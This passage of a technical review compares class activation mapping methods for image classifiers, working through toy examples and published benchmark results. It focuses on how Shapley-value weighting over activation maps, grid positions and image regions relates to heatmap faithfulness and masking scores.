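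XGrad-CAM satisfies the axioms better than Grad-CAM, but how well a method satisfies them does not predict its masking result. Grad-CAM++ violates both axioms badly, yet it caused the largest fall in probability. Fu and colleagues suggest that these violations may explain why people so rarely identified the right class from its heatmaps. That may be so, but the other three methods scored almost the same on that test even though their violations differ widely.

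The sensitivity figure helps explain why the XGrad-CAM weights looked so different from the Shapley weights in Jung and Oh's comparison. The heat that XGrad-CAM assigns to the maps is within 8.5% of the leave-one-out differences, which are close to the Shapley weights. Most of the apparent gap therefore probably comes from dividing by the map's total, which makes the heat add up.

Jung and Oh also tested both kinds of heatmap on ResNet-50. Its head is linear, so LIFT-CAM should use the exact Shapley weights there, and XGrad-CAM should use the same weights divided by each map's total activation. One of their masking scores measures how far the class probability falls when only the highlighted parts stay visible, so lower is better. On ImageNet the two scored almost the same, 13.4% for XGrad-CAM and 13.2% for LIFT-CAM. On COCO, LIFT-CAM did better, with 14.0% against 17.0%. These figures are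 hard to interpret because Grad-CAM scored 15.8% on ImageNet, although Fu and colleagues proved that it coincides with XGrad-CAM on such a network. Jung and Oh may have taken the maps from an earlier point in the network than the proof assumes, or the implementations may differ otherwise.

### One weight per map cannot show where the head used it

Dividing by the total corrects how much heat each map contributes, but not where in the map the heat goes. Suppose a layer has a single map with two cells, A = (1, 3), and the head multiplies the first cell by 2 and the second by 0. The class score is 2. The map is the only player, so its Shapley weight is also 2. The heatmap is 2 · (1, 3) = (2, 6), which is hottest at the second cell, even though that cell has no effect on the score.

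Changing the weight would not help, because any positive weight gives the second cell three times the value of the first, and with a negative weight the ReLU sets the whole heatmap to zero. For example, dividing the weight by the map's total gives (0.5, 1.5), and Grad-CAM, with an average gradient of 1, gives (1, 3). The players of the game are whole maps, so the Shapley value contains no information about positions within them.

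Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, point out that Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, XGrad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM all apply one coefficient to each whole map. They analysed Grad-CAM on a small untrained network with random filters, max pooling and a single linear layer that had no connections to the lower half of the maps. They proved that with more than 20 filters, the expected heat is positive wherever the picture is not completely black, including in the disconnected half.

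The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because in the unused half of a random network the weighted sum of the maps is as likely to be negative as positive. The expected heat there is positive only because the ReLU sets the negative sums to zero. But the method does nothing to keep heat out of the unused half, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues also observed such heat in a trained network. Exact Shapley weights would not prevent it, since they too multiply both halves of a map by the same number.

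### HiResCAM: a gradient for every position

Draelos and Carin proposed HiResCAM as a remedy. It skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

heatmap(i, j) = Σₖ ∂(score)/∂Aₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j)

In the two-cell example, the gradients are 2 and 0, so the heatmap is (2, 0) and the ignored position gets no heat. Keeping the gradients separate also preserves their signs. This matters when a pattern counts for a class at the top of the picture and against it at the bottom, because a single weight would apply equally to both positions.

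If the head is a single linear layer, then before the ReLU and rescaling, HiResCAM's heat at each position is guaranteed to equal that position's contribution to the score. The score is a constant b plus the sum of Wₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j) over all cells of all maps, and the gradient at each cell is the learned number Wₖ(i, j). HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its gradient, so at every position it sums the same terms as the head. A position therefore has positive heat only if its activations raise the score, and the heat over all positions sums to the score minus b.

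Summing the same terms, Wₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j), over all positions in one map gives that map's Shapley weight, and summing them over all maps at one position gives the HiResCAM heat there. Shapley weighting sums the terms within each map, which discards their positions, and then uses the map's activations to spread the sum back over the grid.

The guarantee does not extend to other heads. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method that could provide it for every network. For sensitive uses, they recommended a network that ends in one linear layer, explained by HiResCAM, or by CAM if average pooling comes before that layer.

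With a non-linear head, HiResCAM can be worse than a Shapley-weighted heatmap. In the three-map example, the fur evidence has reached the cap, so its gradients are zero and HiResCAM gives (0, 0, 0, 1). The Shapley-weighted heatmap shows the fur, but HiResCAM leaves it out even though removing both fur maps would lower the score from 5 to 1.

DeepLIFT might combine the advantages of the two. LIFT-CAM sums DeepLIFT's contributions within each map, but one could instead sum them across the maps at each position. In the three-map example, this gives (2, 0.67, 0.67, 1.67), which includes the fur and adds up to 5. For a linear head, the heatmap is the same as HiResCAM's. On VGG-16, however, it would depend on how DeepLIFT passes contributions back through max pooling, which hardly affects LIFT-CAM.

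People also use HiResCAM on models far outside its guarantee. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a paper on monitoring wildlife from the air, applies it to the object detector Faster R-CNN on the grounds that multiplying cell by cell preserves more spatial detail, which matters when the animals are small. Even if it does, the heatmap is no longer an exact breakdown of the score, because the detector has many more layers after the point where the activation maps are taken.

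### The experiments on PASCAL VOC

Draelos and Carin compared HiResCAM with Grad-CAM on PASCAL VOC 2012. They trained variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 on 7,087 images and tested them on 1,449 others that come with object outlines. In both networks, they left out the average pooling and added a convolutional layer with 512 maps, followed by one linear layer with a separate learned weight for every cell.

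On the ResNet variant, the average distance between the Grad-CAM heatmaps and the exact contributions ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes.

Grad-CAM's heatmaps overlapped the objects slightly better than HiResCAM's on the ResNet variant, but the lead shrank to 0.5 percentage points on the DenseNet variant, where HiResCAM did better in 9 of the 20 classes. Draelos and Carin chose the best cut-off between highlighted and background cells separately for each method, class and network, so a poor cut-off cannot explain the result.

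The crowd workers who judged focus also compared the size and shape of the highlighted areas. They more often judged Grad-CAM's area to be bigger in 16 of the 20 classes and smoother or rounder in all 20. Draelos and Carin think Grad-CAM expands the highlighted area beyond what the network used. When an activation map matters in only one place, the averaged gradient spreads heat to every other place where the map is active. This expansion could explain why the workers found Grad-CAM more focused on the object, since a larger and rounder area covers more of it.

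Potted plants were an exception. Workers judged the HiResCAM area larger in 68% of answers and the Grad-CAM area larger in 22%. In one published example, HiResCAM shows that the network relied on other parts of the picture as well as the plant. Grad-CAM highlights only the plant, so someone using it to check the network would have wrongly concluded that the network relied on the plant alone.

Draelos and Carin also show two chest CT scans with lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, and Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. We cannot tell from two published examples how often this happens, but such an error could lead a doctor to reject a network that had used the right part of the scan.

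More recent results on locating objects favour HiResCAM over Grad-CAM. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) divided the share of heat inside the target by the target's share of the picture, so a uniform heatmap scores 1. With maps from a single layer of an EfficientNet, HiResCAM scored 2.02 on brain tumours in MRI scans and Grad-CAM scored 1.65. On PASCAL VOC, HiResCAM scored 1.63 and Grad-CAM scored 1.53.

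Their own method did better still, with 2.19 and 1.72, by keeping only part of the gradients. It arranges them in a table with a row for each position and a column for each map, and keeps only the few strongest patterns. Even the five strongest contain only 63% to 69% of the table's energy (its sum of squares). Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues acknowledge that this gives up some fidelity to the gradients to concentrate the heat. Better localization therefore doesn't show that a method tracks the score more closely.

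### Why average pooling removes the problem of position

Draelos and Carin had to leave out the average pooling because the two methods would otherwise have produced identical heatmaps. Defenders of CAM can point to this, since ResNets and DenseNets normally do have average pooling, which treats every position alike. The head then multiplies every cell of map k by the same learned number, wₖ/Z, where Z is the number of cells, so it cannot multiply one cell by 2 and ignore its neighbour. Each cell contributes wₖ · Aₖ(i, j)/Z, so one weight per map is enough for an exact breakdown.

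The defence is sound for maps taken just before the pooling. For maps taken earlier, the gradients generally differ from cell to cell again, which is why the EfficientNet scores above could differ. The defence does not apply to VGG-16, because its first hidden layer has separate learned parameters for different positions.

Average pooling still leaves the double counting in place. On a standard ResNet, one weight per map is enough if it is the learned weight, and CAM, Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM all produce the exact breakdown. Multiplying the maps by their exact Shapley weights produces it only if each weight is first divided by its map's total.

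### Cutting, rescaling and enlarging

Even an exact breakdown of the score loses information when it becomes a heatmap, because the ReLU sets all positions that count against the class to zero. If two positions contribute 6 and 0, the score is 6. If they contribute 6 and −5, the score is 1, but the heatmap is the same.

Rescaling removes the size of the evidence. Contributions of 6 and 2 look the same as 0.06 and 0.02, so a class to which the network assigns a very low probability can get a heatmap as vivid as the predicted class's. The min-max rescaling that Jung and Oh use also subtracts the smallest value. In a heatmap with values (9, 3, 1, 2), the 1 becomes 0, as if that cell contained no evidence.

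Rescaling also undoes consistency. Suppose a retrained head adds the total of A₁ to the score a second time. The Shapley weight of A₁ rises from 3 to 7 and the other two stay at 1, which satisfies consistency. The heatmap changes from (9, 3, 1, 2) to (21, 7, 1, 2). The collar's cell falls from 22% of the hottest cell's value to 10%, although the maps active there add as much to every coalition as before. Comparing colours across two heatmaps therefore cannot show whether a network relies less on something than it did before.

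The last step is to enlarge the map. Each cell in the last maps of VGG-16 becomes a square of 16 by 16 pixels, and interpolation smooths the edges between squares. The enlarged heatmap contains no more detail than the grid, although its smooth outline can look like the object's contour. Its hottest point is always at the centre of a cell. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate that an object has to cover about four cells, two in each direction, to reliably contain a cell's centre. On a 7 by 7 grid, which is typical of a ResNet, four cells are 8% of the picture. In their experiments, adding a finer layer stopped helping once objects covered between 3.3 and 4.5 cells.

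Enlarging the heatmap also treats each cell as representing only the patch of picture directly beneath it, but the cell's receptive field is much larger. In their experiment with a trained network, Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG-16 so that the head could not use the bottom nine of the 14 rows in the last maps. These rows cover the bottom 144 of the picture's 224 pixel rows when the heatmap is enlarged. But only the bottom 54 pixel rows, 24% of the picture, could not influence the score. The other 90 could, through the receptive fields of the top five rows, though pixels near the edge of a receptive field usually have little effect. Even a perfectly accurate heatmap of the grid would therefore highlight only the top 36% of the picture, although the score could depend on the top 76%.

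## Positions as players: Shap-CAM and ShapleyCAM

When the players are whole activation maps, a CAM method still has to spread each map's credit over the grid, and the Shapley axioms do not cover that step. Shap-CAM and ShapleyCAM avoid it by making each grid position a player, which consists of the values of all the maps at that position. The player's Shapley value is the heatmap's value there.

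Shap-CAM (Zheng et al., 2022) estimates the Shapley values by sampling, while ShapleyCAM (Cai, 2025) uses a formula based on derivatives.

### The three-map example with four players

In the three-map example, the activation maps are A₁ = (3, 1, 0, 0), A₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1) and A₃ = (0, 0, 0, 1), and the class score is min(4, s₁ + s₂) + s₃. Positions 1 and 2 are in the top row, and positions 3 and 4 are in the bottom row. Position 1 holds 3 units of fur, and the other three hold 1 unit each. Position 4 also holds the collar. Removing a position sets all three maps to zero there.

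Position 1 is equally likely to come first, second, third or last in a random order. If it comes first it adds 3, and if it comes second it also adds 3, taking the fur from 1 to 4. If it comes third, the fur is already at 2 and the cap leaves room for only 2 more. If it comes last, there is room for 1. The average is 2.25. Fur contributes 4 to the score in total, so the other three positions share the remaining 1.75 equally and get 0.58 each. Position 4 also gets 1 for the collar, which the head always adds in full. The heatmap is

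(2.25, 0.58, 0.58, 1.58)

which adds up to the score of 5, apart from rounding. With maps as players, the heatmap was (9, 3, 1, 2). Both heatmaps are hottest at position 1, but they disagree about the runner-up. Map weighting puts position 2 second, because it multiplies every cell of A₁ by that map's large weight. In the position game, position 2 gets no more than position 3, which holds the same amount of fur, and position 4 comes second because it has the collar as well.

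In the position game, the heatmap also no longer depends on the scale of the activations, because doubling a map and halving the head's response to it leaves every coalition's score unchanged. Local accuracy, symmetry and consistency now apply to the heatmap's values themselves, at least until the software removes the negative ones and rescales the rest.

However, the heatmap no longer separates the patterns found at one position. The 1.58 at position 4 combines fur and collar, and this game can't divide it between them. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026), which explains classifiers of images with many spectral channels, uses a finer set of players, one for each pair of position and channel. Doing the same with activation maps would make every cell of every map a player, which is about 100,000 players for VGG-16.

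### Shap-CAM

In Shap-CAM, the players are positions and the payoff is the class probability. VGG-16's 14 by 14 grid has 196 players, fewer than half as many as in the map game but still far too many for an exact calculation. Zheng and colleagues therefore average over random orders, as Jung and Oh do for maps, and use 10,000 orders unless they state otherwise. On VGG-16 this takes about 1.95 million passes through the head for each picture.

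They defend the Shapley value partly by arguing that it accounts for interactions between positions. Their example is a pair of positions that raise the class probability when both are present or both are absent, and lower it when only one is present. But the effects of such an interaction can cancel out in the average, as they did in the earlier admissions example. If the probability is 0.9 with both or neither and 0.5 with only one, each position gets a Shapley value of 0, and the heatmap omits both even though removing either one would nearly halve the probability.

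An absent position in Shap-CAM takes the average of the whole activation map instead of zero. In the three-map example, the averages are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so an absent position holds 1.5 units of fur and a quarter of a collar. The fur total then never falls below 4.5 in any coalition, and the cap hides every change in it. Only the collar matters. With the class score as the payoff, the Shapley values are

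(−0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.75)

and the hottest position moves from the top left to the bottom right. Position 1, which had the most heat when the baseline was zero, now counts slightly against the class because it has less collar than average.

These values add up to 0. The same happens in any network whose head starts with average pooling, if the maps come from just before the pooling. The empty coalition then has the same pooled values as the full one, and so the same payoff. If the class score is the payoff and the head is linear after the pooling, the Shapley value of a position is its value in the original CAM minus the average over all positions. Rescaling these values to run from 0 to 1 would then produce the same picture as the original CAM without its ReLU, and sampling 10,000 random orders would only approximate a result that can be computed directly from the learned weights.

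Shap-CAM uses the class probability, so its values on such a network can differ from that simple subtraction, but they still add up to 0. Zheng and colleagues argue for the method by saying that efficiency guarantees some positions get credit if the probability of the full layer exceeds that of the empty one, which gradients do not guarantee. With average pooling, the two probabilities are equal, so this guarantee does not apply. VGG-16, their main test network, has separate learned parameters for different positions after its last pooling step, so the two probabilities are not generally equal there.

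They also used the heatmaps to train a small student network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The student learned to classify the pictures and to produce heatmaps like those of a larger teacher network. Its error rate was 6.69% with Shap-CAM heatmaps, 6.75% with Score-CAM heatmaps and 6.78% without heatmaps. When the student also learned from the teacher's class probabilities, its error rate was 5.37% with Shap-CAM and 5.42% with Score-CAM, a difference of five pictures out of the 10,000 in the test set. This is weak evidence that Shap-CAM describes the teacher better, partly because a heatmap can help a student simply by showing it where the object is.

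### ShapleyCAM replaces the payoff with a formula

Cai keeps the positions as players but avoids running the head on each coalition. The method estimates every payoff from derivatives at a single point, the layer with all its positions present.

Write X for the list of all activations in the layer, Xⱼ for the same list with zeros everywhere except at position j, and X_S for the list with zeros at the positions outside coalition S. U is the payoff and U′ is its gradient at X. A first-order Taylor expansion, which continues the payoff in a straight line from X, gives

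U(X_S) ≈ U(X) + U′ · (X_S − X)

Adding position j to any coalition changes this estimate by U′ · Xⱼ. The change is the same in every order, so it is also the Shapley value:

φⱼ = Σₖ ∂U/∂Aₖ(j) · Aₖ(j)

This is gradient times activation, summed over the maps, which is HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin had justified HiResCAM on the grounds that it gives an exact breakdown when the head is linear. Cai also shows that for other heads, it gives the Shapley values of a game whose payoff is the linear estimate.

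A second-order expansion also includes the curvature of the payoff. It adds the term ½ (X_S − X)ᵀ H (X_S − X), where H is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives at X. Now the effect of adding position j depends on which other positions are present. Over all orders, each of the others comes before j exactly half the time, so the average over orders has a simple form:

φⱼ = (U′ − ½ XᵀH) · Xⱼ

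The only change from HiResCAM is that U′ − ½ XᵀH replaces the gradient U′. Suppose the payoff is the product of two activations, 2 at one position and 3 at another. The payoff is 6, and it is zero if either position is absent, so each position has a Shapley value of 3. Gradient times activation gives each position 6, for a total of twice the payoff. The second-order formula subtracts half of each value, leaving the correct 3. It is exact for every payoff with no terms above second order.

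VGG-16 has 100,352 activations at its last convolutional layer, so the Hessian H would have about 10 billion entries. But the formula needs only the product XᵀH, which software can compute by differentiating U′ · X while holding the second factor fixed. This takes one more backward pass than Grad-CAM. Using a ResNet-50 on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, Cai needed 40 minutes with ShapleyCAM, 30 minutes with Grad-CAM and more than 32 hours with Score-CAM.

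### The default version averages the coefficients

The second-order formula has a separate coefficient for each cell of each map. ShapleyCAM, the default version, averages these coefficients over each map and uses the result as that map's weight, as Grad-CAM does with gradients. A variant called ShapleyCAM-H keeps them separate. Cai sorts CAM methods by this choice:

- **Type I** methods keep a coefficient for every cell, so the heat at a position is its Shapley value under the chosen approximation. HiResCAM and ShapleyCAM-H belong here.
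- **Type II** methods average the coefficients over each map. Grad-CAM and ShapleyCAM belong here.
- **Optimal** methods have coefficients that are already equal within each map, so averaging changes nothing. All four methods qualify if the maps come from just before average pooling.

The argument for averaging is that gradients can be noisy or vanish, whereas activation maps reliably preserve the image's layout. Type II methods therefore keep more of the maps' content, though Cai acknowledges that this may sacrifice the game-theoretic property.

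The loss can be large. The previous section used a single map A = (1, 3) and a head that multiplies the first cell by 2 and ignores the second. With positions as players, the Shapley values are 2 and 0. The averaged coefficient is 1, so a Type II method gives (1, 3). This heatmap is hottest at the position the head ignores, and its values add up to 4 although the score is 2. Except with average pooling, the values in ShapleyCAM's heatmap are not Shapley values, even approximately.

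Cai also uses the position game to decide where to apply the ReLU. A position with a negative Shapley value lowers the payoff, so it makes sense to set it to zero after summing the contributions of all the maps. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM Elementwise, two variants of HiResCAM, set negative terms to zero before summing. If the maps contribute 5 and −6 at a position, the total is −1 and the position should be dark, but these methods drop the −6 and give it a heat of 5.

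Cai illustrated the effect with a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog. The target class was "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid, which ResNet-18 ranked as the least likely class. The methods with an early ReLU still highlighted the animals, while Grad-CAM and ShapleyCAM highlighted essentially nothing. ShapleyCAM-E, a third version of Cai's own method, has an early ReLU and also wrongly highlighted the animals.

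### Before average pooling, only softmax curves

ResNets and many other networks end with average pooling and one linear layer. The class score is then linear in the activations, so H is zero and the first-order formula is exact. If absent positions are set to zero, each position's exact Shapley value is its term in the original CAM, up to scale and before any cutting. Zhou and colleagues' 2015 method therefore already gives the Shapley values of the position game on these networks, without sampling or second derivatives.

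ShapleyCAM still differs slightly from Grad-CAM there, because its payoff is ReST, the class score plus the logarithm of the class probability. Softmax is the only curved part. Write M_k for the CAM map of class k before the ReLU, scaled so that its cells add up to z_k, the class score without its constant. Working out the derivatives of softmax shows that the correction adds

½ · Σ over all classes k of p_k · (z_k − z̄) · M_k

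to the heatmap, where p_k is the probability of class k and z̄ is the average of the z's, weighted by these probabilities. It is a mixture of CAM maps that Grad-CAM could already produce. If only two classes matter, it simply adds more of the difference between their maps, which the ReST heatmap already contains. As the network becomes certain of one class, the correction fades to zero.

The argument extends beyond average pooling. ReLU, max pooling and linear layers make the class score piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero on each piece. The heads of VGG-16, the ResNets, ResNeXt-50 and MobileNet-V2 consist of such operations at both target layers that Cai tested. The whole correction therefore comes from softmax in seven of the eight convolutional networks in those experiments. If the payoff were the class score alone, ShapleyCAM would be identical to Grad-CAM on all seven,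 and ShapleyCAM-H to HiResCAM. This probably explains why their masking scores are so close.

EfficientNet, the remaining convolutional network, has smooth activation functions, and the Swin Transformers have self-attention. With an earlier target layer, their heads have nonzero second derivatives, so the second-order term can add information about the class score.

### One expansion point for every coalition

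A Taylor expansion is reliable near the point where its derivatives are computed. ShapleyCAM computes them with every position present, then uses the expansion for every coalition, including those with one position or none. Averaged over all the orders in which positions can join, half the layer is missing when a position joins, so most coalitions are far from the expansion point.

Cai took the technique from In-Run Data Shapley, a method for valuing training examples. That method expands the effect of a single training step, which changes a model only a little, whereas setting most of a layer to zero is a much larger change.

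In the three-map example, the fur is past the cap when all positions are present, so its gradient and second derivatives are zero. With the class score as the payoff, the first- and second-order formulas both give (0, 0, 0, 1), although the correct values are (2.25, 0.58, 0.58, 1.58). Adding more terms of the expansion would not help, because all the derivatives are zero on a flat piece. In the previous section, adding up DeepLIFT's contributions at each position gave (2, 0.67, 0.67, 1.67). DeepLIFT is therefore far more accurate than ShapleyCAM-H in this example, and it uses one backward pass instead of two.

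The approximation can also fail on the softmax term. If two classes have equal scores when the layer is blank, and the image puts one of them ahead by 1 point, that class's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.73 and the logarithm of the probability rises by 0.38. The first-order formula assigns 0.27 in total and the second-order formula 0.37, so the correction helps a great deal. With a lead of 4 points, the logarithm rises by 0.67, but the two formulas assign only 0.07 and 0.21. With a lead of 10 points, it rises by 0.69, and the second-order formula assigns less than 0.003. Softmax has levelled off by then, so its derivatives reflect almost none of the rise that took place in the smaller coalitions.

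This also qualifies the claim that the heat of a Type I method adds up to the payoff of the full layer minus that of the empty one. The claim holds for the Shapley values of the real game, but the values that HiResCAM and ShapleyCAM-H compute add up to the difference in the approximated payoffs, which is 1 instead of 5 in the capped example. Comparing the heatmap's total with the real difference would take one extra pass through the head and reveal many such failures, though a correct total would not prove that the individual values were right.

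### Regions of the picture as players

Positions in the last layer have overlapping receptive fields, so if one is blank, its neighbours may still hold evidence from the same pixels. Finding out what the network does without part of a picture therefore requires covering that part and running the whole network again. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) describes the usual form of this game. The players are pixels or regions, a fixed baseline replaces the absent ones, and the payoff is the score of one target class, even if the network predicts a different class for the covered picture.

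A 224 by 224 picture has 50,176 pixels, so methods of this kind group them. In *ShapBPT*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) derive the groups from the picture itself. Their algorithm starts with each pixel as its own region. It then repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions whose union has the smallest product of squared colour range, area and square root of perimeter, so regions of similar colour and compact shape merge early. The merging continues until one region covers the whole picture, and the record of the merges is a binary tree.

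ShapBPT then works down the tree from the whole picture. When it splits a region in two, it measures what each part adds with the other part absent and with the other part present, and averages the two results. It repeats this for the smaller regions until it reaches a fixed number of model runs, then divides each remaining region's credit equally among its pixels.

The result is an Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. Regions in other branches of the tree can join only as whole blocks, so the calculation skips many coalitions. Rashid and colleagues state that Owen values generally differ from Shapley values, but they call their Owen values Shapley values for most of the paper.

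In the four-position example, if the tree first separates the top row from the bottom row, the Owen values are (2.25, 0.75, 0.5, 1.5). They still add up to 5, but they no longer satisfy symmetry. Positions 2 and 3 add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, yet position 2 gets 1.5 times as much as position 3, only because position 2 shares a branch with position 1.

Each split takes two model runs, and a region's two halves must be split again in each context they can join. The number of runs therefore roughly quadruples with every level of the tree. By the recurrence in Rashid and colleagues' proof, a full tree with 32 regions takes 682 runs and one with 256 regions takes 43,690. In practice, ShapBPT splits only the regions that seem most important, so it can reach small details with budgets of 100, 500 or 1,000 runs.

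| Method | Players | Computation for one heatmap, after the first forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | positions, first-order approximation | 1 backward pass |
| ShapleyCAM | positions, second-order approximation, then averaged | 2 backward passes |
| Shap-CAM on VGG-16, 10,000 orders | 196 positions | about 1.95 million passes through the head |
| ShapBPT | regions of the picture | 100 to 1,000 runs of the whole network |

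In return, ShapBPT gives finer outlines than a 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 grid can, and it works on models that have no suitable activation maps. Rashid and colleagues applied it to an object detector, two vision transformers and a system that detects defects in hazelnuts from photographs. In the last case the payoff was a reconstruction error, so there was no class score for CAM to explain.

Another test of ShapBPT used an artificial model whose output is the share of the object's pixels that are visible. The exact Shapley value is the same for every pixel of the object and zero for the background, so any error comes from regions that cross the object's edge. With the same number of runs, ShapBPT did better than the SHAP Partition Explainer, an earlier tool that splits the picture into rectangles. The Partition Explainer needed many more runs to reach similar results.

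On 574 ImageNet pictures with a ResNet-50, ShapBPT ranked at or near the top on all four of the paper's measures. Two measure how the output changes as pixels appear or disappear in order of importance, and two measure overlap with the object. The rectangles did slightly better than ShapBPT when pixels appeared and worse when they disappeared. Only Grad-CAM matched ShapBPT on overlap, and it used a tiny fraction of the computation.

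The sharp outlines should be interpreted with some caution because they come from the colours of the picture, not from the model. When ShapBPT stops splitting a region, the region keeps the edge that the merging algorithm gave it, and all the pixels inside get the same heat. If the network used only a dog's muzzle, the heatmap could still follow the outline of the whole head. In a test on 100 pictures with 100 runs each, removing the colour term from the merging rule reduced the best overlap with the object by 24%. Good overlap therefore depends partly on how well colour separates objects from their background.

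In one study, 20 graduate students each ranked four kinds of heatmap for four pictures by how much they helped in understanding the prediction. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the rankings, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME (an older method that fits a simple model to regions fixed in advance) in 10% and the rectangles in 6%. The direct comparison between ShapBPT and Grad-CAM had a p-value of 0.079, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and its 80 rankings came from only 20 people. The students said they preferred ShapBPT because its heatmaps were crisp, which a person can judge without knowing what the network used.

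## Masking tests: how the heatmaps score and what the scores mean

For most networks, nobody knows what the correct heatmap is, so researchers usually test a heatmap by covering parts of the picture. If the heatmap is faithful, the network should stay confident when it sees only the highlighted parts and lose confidence when those parts are covered. Shapley-based CAM methods do well on many of these tests, but so does a heatmap that contains no information. Small changes in the test set-up can also affect the scores far more than changing the weights does.

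### Five measures

The commonest tests multiply the picture by the heatmap, whose values run from 0 to 1. A pixel with full heat stays as it is, one with a heat of 0.5 loses half its brightness, and one with no heat turns black (or takes the average colour, if the software normalises the colours first). Let Y be the class probability for the original picture and O the probability for the masked one. D is the probability under the opposite mask, which multiplies each pixel by 1 minus its heat. Jung and Oh use three measures built from these numbers:

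- **Average Drop** is the average of max(0, Y − O) / Y, as a percentage. Lower is better.
- **Increase in Confidence** is the percentage of pictures for which O is higher than Y. Higher is better.
- **Average Drop in Deletion** is the average of (Y − D) / Y, as a percentage. Higher is better.

Suppose one picture has Y = 0.8, O = 0.6 and D = 0.2, and another has Y = 0.5, O = 0.7 and D = 0.4. The mask lowers the first picture's probability by a quarter and raises the second's, which counts as a drop of zero, so the Average Drop is 12.5%. Increase in Confidence is 50% because the probability rose for one of the two pictures. The opposite mask lowers the probabilities by 75% and 20%, so the Average Drop in Deletion is 47.5%.

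Jung and Oh acknowledge that all three measures favour heatmaps with large values. For example, taking the square root of every heat value turns 0.25 into 0.5 and lets more of the picture through, but doesn't change the ranking of the pixels.

Insertion and deletion curves use only the heatmap's ranking of the pixels. Insertion starts from a blank picture and adds the hottest pixels first, and deletion starts from the full picture and removes pixels in the same order. Each score is the area under the curve of the class probability against the fraction of pixels added or removed. A good heatmap has a large insertion area and a small deletion area. If the probability for the first picture is 0, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8 with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pixels present, the insertion area is 0.6. If removing pixels in the same steps takes the probability from 0.8 to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, the deletion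 area is 0.2.

### Do weights closer to the Shapley values score better?

Jung and Oh tested VGG-16 on 1,000 randomly chosen images from each of three data sets. The table gives the Average Drop in per cent. The first three rows all use SHAP-CAM, with an increasing number of random orders.

| Method | ImageNet | PASCAL VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-CAM, 1 order | 28.16 | 22.93 | 23.98 |
| SHAP-CAM, 10 orders | 27.54 | 17.53 | 19.07 |
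| SHAP-CAM, 100 orders | 27.48 | 16.71 | 18.27 |
| LIFT-CAM | 29.15 | 17.15 | 18.65 |
| Ablation-CAM | 29.41 | 25.49 | 23.99 |
| Score-CAM | 29.91 | 17.49 | 23.66 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 30.53 | 17.20 | 20.87 |
| XGrad-CAM | 31.36 | 30.04 | 29.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 31.89 | 30.73 | 30.74 |

Using 100 orders instead of 1 cuts the Average Drop by about 6 points on PASCAL VOC but by less than 1 on ImageNet, where a single order already comes close to the exact weights. With 100 orders, SHAP-CAM also beats every other method on Increase in Confidence and Average Drop in Deletion on all three data sets. Jung and Oh conclude that the closer the weights are to the Shapley values, the better the heatmap highlights the region that distinguishes the object.

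The experiment with random orders supports a narrower claim, because using more orders both brings the weights closer to the Shapley values and averages out noise. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with another rule that has equally little noise, such as an average over orders with unequal probabilities. Without that comparison, it is possible that any stable average would have done as well.

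Comparing different methods is a harder test of the claim, and the claim does badly on Average Drop. On PASCAL VOC, Score-CAM's weights have a cosine similarity of only 0.181 to the Shapley weights, compared with 0.888 for Ablation-CAM, yet Score-CAM has the better Average Drop (17.49% against 25.49%). Grad-CAM++, with a similarity of 0.329, nearly ties with LIFT-CAM, which has a similarity of 0.918. On ImageNet, a single random order beats LIFT-CAM by a full point, although its weights are probably further from the exact ones (a similarity of about 0.94 against 0.98).

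Score-CAM's success probably comes from how it sets its weights. It masks the picture with each activation map in turn, and a map gets a large weight if the network still gives the class a high score. *DiffCAM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines the weight as that score divided by the sum of the scores for all the maps, while Cai describes a softmax over the scores. Either way, Score-CAM gives more weight to activation maps that work well as masks, and Average Drop then tests how well their weighted sum works as a mask.

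On the other measures, closeness to the Shapley values predicts the results remarkably well. These are the ImageNet figures from the same experiments:

| Method | Similarity to the Shapley weights | Average Drop in Deletion (%) | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT-CAM | 0.980 | 32.95 | 0.471 | 0.087 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.972 | 32.52 | 0.469 | 0.087 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.489 | 30.60 | 0.443 | 0.089 |
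| XGrad-CAM | 0.406 | 30.48 | 0.446 | 0.088 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.385 | 27.98 | 0.435 | 0.097 |
| Score-CAM | 0.195 | 27.52 | 0.435 | 0.100 |

Average Drop in Deletion ranks the six methods in the same order as similarity does. The insertion and deletion areas also give this order, except that Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM swap places. On PASCAL VOC and COCO, the rankings by Average Drop in Deletion and by similarity differ only in swaps between neighbouring methods.

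The size of the heatmaps does not seem to explain this. A larger heatmap removes more of the picture under the opposite mask, so it should do better on Average Drop in Deletion. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) reports higher average heat for Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM than for Grad-CAM on VGG-16, but Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM come last in the table.

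A likelier explanation is that Shapley weights measure how the score changes as evidence is added or removed, and insertion and deletion do something similar with pixels. Score-CAM has the same kind of advantage on Average Drop. The tests remove pixels from the picture, though, whereas the Shapley game removes whole activation maps from the target layer, so it is a real finding that weights based on removing maps predict the results of removing pixels. But the evidence comes from six methods on a single network, and Jung and Oh report no standard errors for differences as small as the one between LIFT-CAM and Ablation-CAM.

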